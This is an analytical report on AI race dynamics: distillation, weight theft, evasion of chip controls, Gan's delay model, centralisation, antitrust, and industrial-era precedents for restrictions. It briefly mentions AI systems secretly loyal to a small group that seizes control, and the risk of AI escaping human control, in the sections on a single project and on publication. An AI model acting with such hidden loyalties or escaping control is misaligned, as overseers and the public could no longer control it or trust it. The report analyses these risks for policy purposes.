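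Companies routinely distil their own models, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaches the competitor's terms of service, which is more a contractual matter than a criminal one. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation for how quickly Chinese rivals were closing the gap. Anthropic competes with those companies and was asking for tighter export controls, so it had reasons to stress distillation's role.

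The delays at Z.AI are better evidence. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a story carried by The Business Times, that GLM-5.5 is late partly because American safeguards against distillation have become more effective. If losing access to other companies' outputs slowed Z.AI down, those outputs must have been useful. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 in late November. The model has 750 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, the company can make its own advances as well as copy others.

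Blocking a customer also does little if it can switch to another supplier. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Moonshot switched suppliers after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. A laboratory that is alone in protecting its outputs has the same problem as one that is alone in slowing down, because the benefit depends on what the others do.

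The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes chip restrictions and the crackdown on distillation as a combined threat to methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. Distillation lets a follower reach an existing level of ability more cheaply, but somebody else has to build the stronger model first. To go beyond that level, the follower needs chips.

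### Stolen weights

Breaking into a company's computers to steal its model weights is a crime, but it is hard to measure because the company still has the original files. Neither CNAS nor Epoch AI tries to count stolen models. Howard was right that copying the weights is easy. At one byte per parameter, a model with three trillion parameters takes three terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. As the discussion of leads noted, security at AI companies would probably not stop a determined state.

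American export law has loosened its controls on model weights while tightening those on chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control category for certain model weights as part of a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the system, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category, according to Morrison Foerster. Stealing weights remains illegal under other laws, but the export rules now do much more to stop a rival from getting chips than from getting the models trained on them.

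Stealing a model can close the gap with the legal frontier immediately, which no shipment of chips can do. But the thief gets no chips and the victim continues its own research, so the value of the copy depends on when the theft happens and how much compute the thief already has.

### Volunteers with gaming computers

Howard thought compute limits were hopeless mainly because volunteers could pool their machines. He wrote in 2023 that the world was using more computing capacity for games than for AI. He also quoted Yo Shavit, an AI policy researcher, who had warned that enforcing such limits exhaustively would require policing people's personal computers.

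Shavit's warning is a serious objection to policing every chip. But a government would have to police every chip to keep volunteers away from the frontier only if their machines could reach it. SETI@home and Folding@home, the precedents Howard cited, could give each computer a piece of work to finish by itself. Computers training one large model have to keep exchanging results, and a home internet connection is thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. Volunteers would also need almost 200 gaming cards, each with 16 gigabytes of memory, just to store one copy of a three-trillion-parameter model.

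Matching a leading company would also take a very large number of volunteers. If each volunteer's computer did a twentieth of the work of an H100 and was available for half the day, it would take about 26 million volunteers to match xAI's compute at the end of 2025, even if slow connections wasted none of their computing time. Better methods could reduce the need for communication, and a few thousand enthusiasts might well train a useful small model, which would generally be legal. But they are unlikely to overtake a company with hundreds of thousands of chips.

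A more realistic form of decentralised training links large data centres over a network. The November rule already covers this by adding up the compute of linked sites.

### How far behind an evader would be

Gan's model, in which a lab at full speed puts 50% of its compute into research and finishes in 18 months, gives a rough idea of what a shortage of chips costs. For any other lab, Gan's formula for the arrival time, T, in months, comes to:

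2^(T/12) = 1 + √(C₀/C) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Here C₀ is the full-speed lab's starting research compute and C is the other lab's. The square root reflects Gan's assumption that compute has diminishing returns, and the powers of two appear because the research that a lab's growing stock of chips can support doubles every year. Gan applies the formula to labs that reduce the share of their compute used for research. The application to an evader with fewer chips and the results below are this reference's own illustrations.

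Suppose an evader has a tenth of a lawful lab's compute and also puts 50% of it into research. Then C₀/C is 10, the right-hand side is 1 + 3.16 × 1.83 = 6.78, and T is about 33 months.

| Evader's compute, compared with the lawful lab's | Months to finish | Months behind a full-speed lab |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 22 | 4 |
| A tenth | 33 | 15 |
| A hundredth | 51 | 33 |
| A thousandth | 71 | 53 |

The first row also shows why high black-market prices are a fairly weak deterrent. A buyer who pays double the legal price gets half as many chips for the same money, which means a delay of only four months.

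A rule that slows the lawful lab affects it like a loss of chips. If the rule halves the lab's research speed, the lab takes 22 months and still finishes 11 months before an evader with a tenth of its compute. The evader overtakes it only if the rule cuts the lab's research below a tenth of full speed, equivalent to leaving it with less than 5% of its compute. Most compliance costs economists have measured are far smaller.

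However, the common rule that works best in Gan's model is far stricter, and lawful labs take 69 months under it. An evader with a tenth of one lab's compute would finish three years before them, and an evader with a thousandth would finish only about two months after them. The more a rule slows lawful developers, the fewer chips an evader needs to beat them, so a near-halt would require almost perfect enforcement.

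These results assume that the evader starts with an equally capable model, knows the same methods, and adds chips at the same rate, doubling its compute every six months. The last assumption favors the smuggler. If the evader's compute doubled only once a year, it would need 47 months instead of 33, and if its compute never grew, it would need 100. Stopping new supplies can therefore matter more than finding every chip already smuggled in. The square-root relationship between compute and the pace of research has a smaller effect. If the pace rose in direct proportion to compute, and a full-speed lab still took 18 months, the evader would need 37.

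An evader could get a head start by stealing a lab's AI. In Gan's model, a full-speed lab takes about 15 months to get halfway through the capability index and about three more to finish. If an evader with a tenth of the compute stole the lab's AI at the halfway point, it would finish in month 23, only five months behind. The lawful lab would still win at full speed, but the thief would draw level if a regulator made the lab pause its research for about six months after the theft.

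### Which evaders could compete

A tenth of xAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be about 66,000 H100-equivalents, more than 27 times the appliance company's order. On Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, only the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases are larger, and the new indictment refers to more than one Megaspeed customer. An evader also needs buildings, a lot of electricity and experienced staff. A criminal gang or a small company is very unlikely to assemble all this, although it could do serious harm with a model someone else built.

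A state could keep up with the legal frontier. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had nearly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, which is about three times as many as xAI had. A national project that seized a third of them would have matched xAI, but it would have badly hurt the companies that lost their chips. Such a project would be slower if it had to rely on Chinese chips. CNAS reports that only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 used Chinese chips in training. Chinese chips are expensive to make in large numbers and their software is full of bugs, but Epoch AI expects that developers could still train on them at extra cost when Western chips are hard to get.

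Large firms such as Moonshot and Alibaba are the other plausible rivals. They have the staff and the money, and their own government doesn't treat using American chips as a crime. They have mostly trailed the leaders so far, but closely enough to benefit if a rule sharply slowed the leaders.

Howard's claim that nobody can enforce limits on training compute is therefore too strong. The American controls leaked badly, mostly through smuggling and legal rentals and hardly at all through volunteers. But even a leaky limit can cause delay, and in a race that may be enough. Howard's claim is more convincing for a rule meant to keep a fixed level of capability away from everyone. If developers can match a model of two or three trillion parameters with one of 750 billion, as Z.AI says it has done, they will need fewer chips each year to reach the same level. A government would have to keep lowering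 its limit until it was trying to control computers that ordinary businesses own.

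## Does the race push AI into the hands of a few?

The shortage of chips keeps most law-abiding newcomers away from the frontier, as well as most evaders. Centralisation, the gathering of frontier AI in the hands of a few companies or states, could therefore happen without anyone intending it. Rules that only large firms can afford to follow, or that make newcomers ask permission, might add to it, as might governments that merge private projects or take them over.

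### The cost of staying in the race

The cost of a frontier model has risen quickly since Howard put it at around $100 million in 2023. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold each year since 2020. On that trend, a run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual scale for frontier development in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A newcomer with that much money would still lack the established laboratories' know-how.

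The leaders are also adding compute very fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

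Success in one round of the race helps a company pay for the next, which can keep the same companies in front when high costs alone wouldn't. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and customers' payments finance more compute. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that users' corrections help a company improve its model, and that customers find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. They also point to the research feedback loop that Howard feared. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, also find economies of scale and scope, meaning that a large developer can spread its spending over more users and products.

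Even so, the market for models is not yet very concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured each stage of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of equal-sized firms scores 10,000 divided by the number of firms. US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

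| Stage | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

The first row probably understates concentration. Its data come from OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to many companies' models, so it attracts people who like to switch. The data leave out people who go straight to a developer, and OpenAI alone has about a billion users. Ownership of compute is also becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent nearly all of their compute from other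 companies.

The five leading laboratories together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which would be roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. That share assumes a world total of about 22 million, which follows if 660,000 smuggled chips made up about 3% of it. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years.

Open-weight models work against this trend, because a company can run one without depending on its developer. By Akimitsu's count, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting such models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese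 open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would send some customers back to the leading American developers, although the chairs also recommended building up American open models.

The spread of Chinese models has brought more companies into frontier AI, but few new countries. When Akimitsu grouped frontier models by their developers' nationality, the concentration index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, but Chinese and American organisations already produced 89% of the 164 models in 2025.

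### Rules that favour large firms

A safety rule with a fixed cost burdens small developers most. If compliance costs $20 million, it adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but triples the cost of a $10 million one. Evidence from other laws fits this pattern. Small American banks reported higher compliance costs after Dodd-Frank, and established firms became more dominant in European AI patenting after the GDPR.

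But by the same arithmetic, compliance costs probably do little to concentrate frontier development in fewer companies, because frontier companies spend far more on compute. These costs matter more to the smaller companies that might one day become rivals. A government can spare those companies by applying the rule only above a certain amount of compute, although some might then stay below the threshold, as French firms did.

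A regulator can refuse a licence even to a company that is able to pay. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, warns that established firms lobby for licensing hurdles and longer patents to protect themselves. He argues that in China, licences, credit and contracts increasingly go to politically reliable conglomerates, while the most innovative firms tend to be those without strong connections, such as DeepSeek. These examples show how officials and incumbents can misuse licensing, but they are weaker evidence about a narrow licence for the most dangerous models, which few companies could afford to build anyway.

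### Governments that want a single project

Governments might centralise AI to win the race or to keep control of the technology. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was explicit about the first motive in its 2024 report, which called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that the state was much more involved in developing nuclear weapons, space travel and telecommunications than it has been in AI. It also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that companies may be unable to protect their models' weights from well-resourced states without government help. A government that provides this protection may want control in return.

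Pooling chips would make a national project faster. Gan doesn't study mergers, but the formula used above for evaders can roughly estimate the gain. The five American laboratories together used 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If a laboratory with OpenAI's compute took 18 months to finish, a merged project that put the same share of its compute into research would take about 12 months. It would take longer if the merger created bureaucracy or drove away staff.

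The evidence that governments will do this is thin. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman observed in *The Manhattan Trap* that the commission's proposal had not yet had much influence on American policy, which aimed at a general technological lead over China. A government that mainly wants security could take the less drastic step of requiring it of several private projects or providing it to them.

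### Are fewer competitors safer?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its budget into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

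In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

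Suppose, for illustration, that achieving AGI safely is worth 1 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −4 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. The expected value of achieving AGI is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. But a firm that drops out while its rivals continue can expect −1.2, because it faces the same danger with no chance of winning. Each firm does better by staying in, provided that its own participation adds little to the danger, although all of them would prefer that nobody built AGI.

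The right policy on compute also depends on the critical size. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, it can also make AGI safer because firms can do more safety work, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. A tax on chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In the model, a public project that puts safety first could also help, since private firms may respond by becoming more cautious.

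The pressure to cut corners may also explain why AI companies ask for regulation while they race. A company might want relief from that pressure, or it might hope to shut out newcomers, as Frey fears. The details of its proposals could help to tell these motives apart, because a rule that burdens only small firms could keep newcomers out but wouldn't relieve the pressure from the company's strongest rivals.

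Gan also finds that more competitors make the race more dangerous. The second column of the table gives the threshold, in cumulative hazard, that a month's delay must meet before a lab will slow down alone.

| Number of labs | Hurdle | Compute used for research | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.083 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.106 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

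Each additional lab raises the hurdle because every lab then bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has one more rival to take the prize from. The risk rises little from three labs to four because four labs already use as much compute as they can for research after setting aside 5% for safety. By the same formula, a single lab would behave exactly like three labs under a common rule, with a risk of 6%.

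These figures assume that adding labs doesn't by itself increase the total danger. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the overall risk still rises with each additional lab, from one to five. Gan also gives each lab its own supply of compute, however many labs there are, so the table doesn't describe a merger in which two labs pool their chips. It also leaves out foreign competitors, who could keep a domestic monopoly racing.

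A year before the joint paper, Polborn reached a different conclusion in a paper he wrote alone, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In its model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its system. Looser restrictions make the system more competitive, and the least restricted system determines the risk for everyone. One developer is again safer than two, but beyond two, additional rivals make developers more careful, because loosening restrictions slightly does less to change who wins when there are many competitors.

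The most dangerous number of developers depends on the size of the prize. In Polborn's equations, the incentive to be reckless is proportional to (N − 1)π/(N(N + π)), where N is the number of developers and π is the value of winning divided by the harm from a catastrophe. If the value of winning is smaller than the harm, two developers are worst. If it is between one and five times as large, three are worst.

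The two models differ mainly in what developers give up for safety. In the joint paper, they give up money that could have bought speed, and having more firms spreads the money more thinly. In the earlier one, they give up only competitive strength. A single developer is the best case in both, but the models differ on whether reducing four competitors to two would help. A merger or a strict licensing scheme is more likely to cause that kind of reduction than to create a monopoly.

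Monopoly doesn't guarantee caution either. Choi and colleagues study when companies release AI that may turn out to be unsafe. In their model, a monopolist releases it at the right time only if the share of the harm it pays for equals its share of the total benefit to itself and consumers. If consumers gain twice as much as the company, for instance, the company should pay for a third of the harm. A monopolist that pays less than this is too willing to take risks.

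Choi and colleagues find that competition between two companies can cause premature release, especially when their systems are so similar that they are likely to be either both safe or both unsafe. Competition can also delay release, when each company waits for the other to find out whether the technology is safe. Most of these models omit other reasons competitors sometimes have to be careful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes that companies can expose flaws in each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and win customers who want safer products.

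### If every lab published its findings

In Gan's model, labs could stop racing without merging or agreeing on a limit if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. The labs would then advance together, so none could gain a lead by working faster. Each lab's research would also make every lab's systems more dangerous, so a lab could no longer ignore most of the danger it creates. Labs would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, and the risk would fall from 75% to 6%. Removing only the reward for speed, while labs keep their findings private, would leave the risk at 12%.

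Publishing finished models, as Howard wanted, wouldn't have the effect that Gan describes, because the developer would have had a head start while building them. Gan names three problems with publication in practice. Delays and research kept private give labs a reason to race again, and findings that reach foreign rivals could help a state that publishes nothing in return. Gan counts only the danger that AI escapes human control, so the result leaves out the danger that people might use published methods to cause harm.

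Labs have strong reasons not to publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. A lab that published alone would give away its lead and learn nothing from its rivals, so publishing, like limiting research, needs a rule that applies to all labs.

### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down may break laws against cartels. To a customer, an agreement to delay better models can look much like an agreement to restrict supply. The US Department of Justice judges qualifying joint research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. This gives companies some room to cooperate on safety, but they can be less sure that an agreement on speed would be legal.

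The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, but its six signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that this might raise antitrust concerns. Gan thinks there is a case for treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. But the model contains no prices or demand, so it can't show that customers would be better off, and Gan doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

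Merging would be no easier. If two of three equal labs merged, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would rise from 3,333 to 5,556, far above the level that American authorities call highly concentrated. Antitrust law can therefore keep labs from merging, even though more competitors make racing worse in Gan's model, and also discourage them from agreeing to stop. A law that set the limit directly would largely avoid this conflict, because the companies would be obeying it instead of making a deal.

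### What a single project could do with its power

A government could also end competition at home by creating a single AI project. Forethought finds it very unclear whether this would be better or worse than having several Western projects, but its best guess is that it would be worse. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could reduce it anyway and teams inside the project might still compete.

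A single American project could ease or intensify the race with China. If it widened the American lead, there would be more time for a pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, and a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. The effect on security is also uncertain. One project has fewer systems to defend and could get more help from the state, but it would be a more valuable target for thieves and rivals who wanted to destroy it.

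Forethought's main worry is that a single AI project would make power easier to abuse. The project would have no competitor able to expose wrongdoing and no commercial need to share its best systems with the public, and it would work more closely with the government. A small group could then seize control more easily, for instance by building AI systems secretly loyal to them. The state could add checks, such as letting many companies sell access to the project's models, but the project's leaders might later remove those checks. Competition is harder to abolish because independent companies want to survive.

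Katzke and Futerman argue that winning the race to superintelligent AI could end the democracy that a national project was meant to protect. Supporters of such a project believe that the AI would let one state overpower every other army. If so, it would also let the few people who controlled it overpower the rest of their own country. This objection relies on the same assumption as the case for the project, that a lead in AI would be decisive. If no lead is decisive, a coup is less of a danger, but there is also less reason for the project.

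One proposed safeguard is to share control between countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, and that a coalition of democracies should therefore run the project. According to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, each member would insist on checks because it would fear losing power to the others. That seems a better protection than one government's promise, although the same mistrust would make the coalition harder to form.

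### Shared failures and slower innovation

Concentration can do harm even if nobody abuses it. Choi and colleagues warn that if banks and hospitals rely on a few AI systems, one flaw could disrupt many of them at once. More developers would reduce this risk only if their systems were really different, and many developers depend on the same suppliers. TSMC alone does about 90% of the advanced packaging for AI chips, and Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips. Akimitsu argues that losing such a supply altogether is a greater danger than paying more for it. If an input made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise would add less than 1% to that cost, but without the input nobody could make the chip.

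Outsiders also find it harder to check the leaders' claims. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that researchers without large amounts of compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems, even if they are formally free to study what they like.

Frey also argues that centralisation slows innovation, because central planners can manage familiar tasks but do badly when nobody knows which approach will work. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik but then fell behind in computing, where its planned centre at Zelenograd could not match the many independent firms of Silicon Valley. Japan excelled at improving production, which took up about two-thirds of its research and development, but stalled when the most important advances came in software. By contrast, American antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T opened markets to new firms.

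Later events have weakened Frey's evidence about AI itself. In September 2025 he cited language models' score of about 5% on a reasoning test as a sign that making them larger was not enough, but the largest developers have continued to set records. He also said Microsoft and OpenAI held 70% of the commercial market. In July 2026 no provider had more than 19% of usage on OpenRouter, though the two figures measure different things. His historical evidence is more persuasive, but it includes only economies that centralised for decades. The Manhattan Project was also centralised, and it solved a problem full of unknowns in a few years.

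How much a merger would reduce innovation therefore depends on what remains to be discovered. If developers can reach much more capable AI by scaling up their current systems, one well-funded project could do it. If they need several new ideas, a single project might miss them, including ideas about how to make AI safe.

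## Did industrialisation reward those who ignored restrictions?

Long before AI, people feared that their country's rules would let its rivals win. During industrialisation, European governments restricted the movement of machines and skilled workers, the use of new machines, working hours and a poison used in matches. In each case somebody evaded the restriction or was never subject to it, so these cases are a rough test of whether such people win.

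### Britain's bans on artisans and machines

In the 18th century Britain led the world in textile machinery and tried to keep the machines and the people who understood them at home. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely in 1824 and lifted the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. These laws were export controls, like today's American controls on chips, so their history can show whether evaders get what they need, but not whether careless developers beat careful ones.

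The easiest way to smuggle technology out of Britain was to recruit skilled workers. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that French manufacturers visited English workshops and lured workers away with high wages, then held them in France with contracts, debts and a passport system. British engineers and entrepreneurs set up many of the first French cotton mills, according to an LSE article. Samuel Slater left Derbyshire for America after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded an immigrant for building a textile machine. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island.

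How quickly Americans could reproduce a British machine depended partly on how hard it was to build. James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny in 1770, and an immigrant who left Liverpool in May 1774 built one in Philadelphia within about a year. The more complicated water frame, which Richard Arkwright patented in 1769, took 21 years, until Slater's mill. A spinning mule, more complicated still, reached Philadelphia in 1783, but the man who tried to assemble it failed. Jeremy concludes that in this early period a machine was of little use without a mechanic who understood it. The bans explain only part of these delays, because market conditions and technical difficulties also held the Americans back.

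By the 1840s smuggling had standard prices. In *Exportation of machinery*, an 1841 debate printed in Hansard (the record of debates in Parliament), a Manchester MP quoted figures from the machine makers. Smugglers charged 10% to 25% of a small machine's value, 40% to 50% for a bulky one, and an average of 25% for all the machinery in a cotton mill. One exporter boasted of shipping 500 "spiral cutters", used to finish woollen cloth, as "chaff cutters", which are farm tools. French customs also rewarded smuggling. According to an MP's complaint in Hansard, France in 1825 charged a 35% duty on machines that could legally leave Britain, but readily admitted a machine if the importer swore that it had been smuggled.

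The law also left a large gap by letting manufacturers freely export machine tools, which are used to make other machines. In 1841 another MP described these tools as "pregnant with machinery itself". Each year manufacturers exported about as many of them as eight or ten of the largest British machine works used.

According to Hansard, William Gladstone, the minister who proposed repeal, told the Commons in 1843 that foreign manufacturers who relied on smugglers had once paid 50% more for machinery than British ones, but that Belgian workshops had since reduced the difference to 20% or 30%. If Britain lifted the ban, foreigners would still pay about 10% for transport and 10% to 15% in import duty, so they would save only 5% to 10%. Opponents of repeal had themselves calculated that machinery accounted for no more than 5% of the value of the finished goods, so repeal would make foreign goods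 at most half a percent cheaper.

The Earl of Stanhope, who opposed repeal, noticed an inconsistency in the government's case, since ministers said that the ban stopped nothing yet expected its removal to bring British machine makers many orders. In his speech, also in Hansard, he proposed making machine makers report their customers to officials. But Gladstone's figures suggest that the ban worked as a tax, in which case both of the ministers' claims could be nearly true. The tax was too low to stop foreigners from spinning cotton but high enough to make building machines worthwhile for Belgians. Belgian machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838. In Zurich, by contrast, workshops reportedly stopped making cotton machinery once Britain relaxed its restrictions, because they could not compete with Lancashire.

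Most of these numbers come from people who wanted repeal, and the machine makers stood to gain from selling abroad. But a customs official had been calling the law ineffective since 1824. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), based on the government's own records, also concludes that the bans became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

Those who evaded the ban gained an industry but not dominance. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, a blog post on economic history, doubts that the ban slowed France much, because it was so leaky. French spinning still looked backward around 1860, long after repeal, so something else must have held it back. New England did better, adopting ring spinning and the fully automatic loom long before Lancashire.

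Countries that industrialised after Britain also needed customers for their goods. Juhász (2014) found in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* that the parts of Napoleon's empire that war cut off from British goods expanded mechanised cotton spinning more than regions that remained exposed to British competition. As late as 1850, France and Belgium had larger cotton-spinning industries than continental countries that had gone without this protection.

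### Governments that sided with the machines

The British law of 1695 protected the stocking frame, a knitting machine that the English crown had once refused to support. According to a traditional story, Elizabeth I denied its inventor, William Lee, a patent in 1589 because the machine would take work from hand knitters.

In his 2019 book *The Technology Trap*, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that rulers before industrialisation often blocked machines because they had more to fear from unemployed craftsmen than to gain from higher output. Guilds, the associations that controlled trades in many towns, also pressed them to ban machines. Governments began to side with machine owners because rivalry between states meant that a government that blocked machines risked falling behind in trade and war.

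The ribbon loom, which wove many ribbons at once, fits his argument. Guilds fought it across Europe, and an imperial edict of 1685 banned it in Germany. Basel let its merchants use the loom despite protests from its guild, and the city became a centre of ribbon making and remained one until the 20th century. The economists Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente attribute such cases to competition between towns. A guild could profitably block a machine while its members had the local market to themselves, but not when a neighbouring town could sell the same goods for less. Guilds were not always hostile to new technology. The historian S. R. Epstein argued that they spread it by training apprentices and through craftsmen who travelled for work.

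British officials used the race argument openly. After rioters destroyed cotton machines in Lancashire in 1779, magistrates at Preston resolved that banning the machines would only move them abroad, "to the detriment of the trade of Britain". Parliament had already made it a capital crime to destroy a mill, and in 1809 it repealed a 1551 ban on the gig mill, a machine for finishing cloth. In 1812 the government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, workers who broke machines.

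Restrictions did collapse in this case, and those who mechanised first gained a lead that lasted for generations. But in 1779 Britain's competitors were still struggling to copy its machines, so the magistrates were responding to what foreigners might do later. Domestic politics also influenced the government's choice, because mill owners and merchants had far more influence in Parliament than weavers, most of whom could not vote. And the rules that collapsed had protected workers' jobs, so this case doesn't show what happens to rules against a danger that rulers also face.

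### Shorter hours and foreign competition

Opponents of factory laws also warned of foreign competition. An act of 1833 limited children under 13 in textile mills to 48 hours a week and appointed inspectors, and campaigners then demanded a ten-hour day for older workers. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior replied that a mill working eleven and a half hours a day made all its net profit in the last hour. He argued that if mills closed an hour earlier, they would lose that profit and foreign competitors would take the trade.

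Senior imagined a mill with annual sales of £115,000 and costs of £105,000. Losing one hour of its 11½-hour working day would cut sales by £10,000, its entire profit. But he wrongly assumed that costs would stay fixed. A mill that closes earlier uses less cotton and wears out its machines more slowly. If three-fifths of the costs fell in line with output, the mill would save about £5,500 and lose a little under half its profit. The loss would be smaller if rested workers produced more per hour.

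In 1847 Parliament limited women and workers under 18 to ten hours a day. Some employers evaded the limit by staggering shifts in relays, so that inspectors could not tell how long anyone had worked. When a court accepted this practice in 1850, Parliament fixed the times of day between which these workers could be in the mill, although it let them work half an hour longer on weekdays. Unlike evasion of the machinery ban, which led to repeal, this evasion led to a rule that inspectors could enforce more easily.

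The ten-hour law did not bring the predicted ruin. British mills used over 80% more raw cotton in 1860 than in 1850, and *Lancashire in Decline* dates the industry's disastrous decline to the years after the First World War, seven decades after the law. This doesn't prove that shorter hours did no harm, since the industry might have grown even faster without them. Britain also had a large lead in machinery and skills, and a leader that far ahead can accept a rule that might make it lose a closer race.

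Limits on working hours also spread. In 1905 the British home secretary said that proposed international restrictions on night work by women fell short of existing English law (Hansard, 1905). Governments agreed such a convention the following year, and a minister told the Lords that Britain had to make only two small changes to its laws (Hansard, 1907). EBSCO's *Bern Convention Prohibits Night Work for Women* adds that the convention influenced laws in parts of Asia and Latin America, but that the United States was a notable exception. The United States overtook Britain as an industrial power, but its population, resources and huge domestic market explain this far better than night work by women does.

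### White phosphorus and a shared ban

White phosphorus made matches that lit on almost any surface, but its vapour entered factory workers' jaws through decayed teeth and rotted the bone. *The dark history of Frutigen's match factories* (Egli, 2025) reports more than 100 cases of this disease, phossy jaw, in and around one Swiss town between 1850 and 1900. With about 200 people in the factories, a worker's risk was over 1% a year.

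Switzerland first tried to ban these matches on its own. A decree of 1879 prohibited them from January 1881, but the authorities repealed it two years later, mainly under pressure from Frutigen, whose factories supplied about half the Swiss market. A second ban took effect in July 1900, and there were no new cases after that. Several factory owners gave up, complaining that safe matches were more complicated and expensive to make.

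Exporters had more to lose from a ban at home, because it would not stop foreign rivals from selling cheap phosphorus matches to their customers abroad. Norway and Sweden banned the sale of these matches at home but still let factories make them for export, according to Hansard (1908). This compromise protected their trade better than their workers. French politicians considered cracking down on contraband matches so that the state match monopoly could afford a ban, according to Gordon's *Union struggle 1896–1898*.

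In 1905 an international conference at Berne drafted a common ban that would take effect only if every state at the conference accepted it, along with Japan, a leading producer. Such a condition removes the fear of acting alone but gives every participant a veto. According to a document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, Belgium cited the need for general acceptance when it refused to join in 1906. Britain, Austria, Hungary, Spain, Portugal and Sweden also stayed out.

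Seven countries went ahead without the condition: Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland. At least four of them had already stopped using white phosphorus, so the agreement partly served to make existing bans harder to reverse. The treaty, reproduced in the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909), required each member to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Members had to enforce the ban themselves and exchange their laws and reports on how they applied them. They could not withdraw for the first five years, and after that had to give a year's notice. The treaty set up no international inspectors or penalties.

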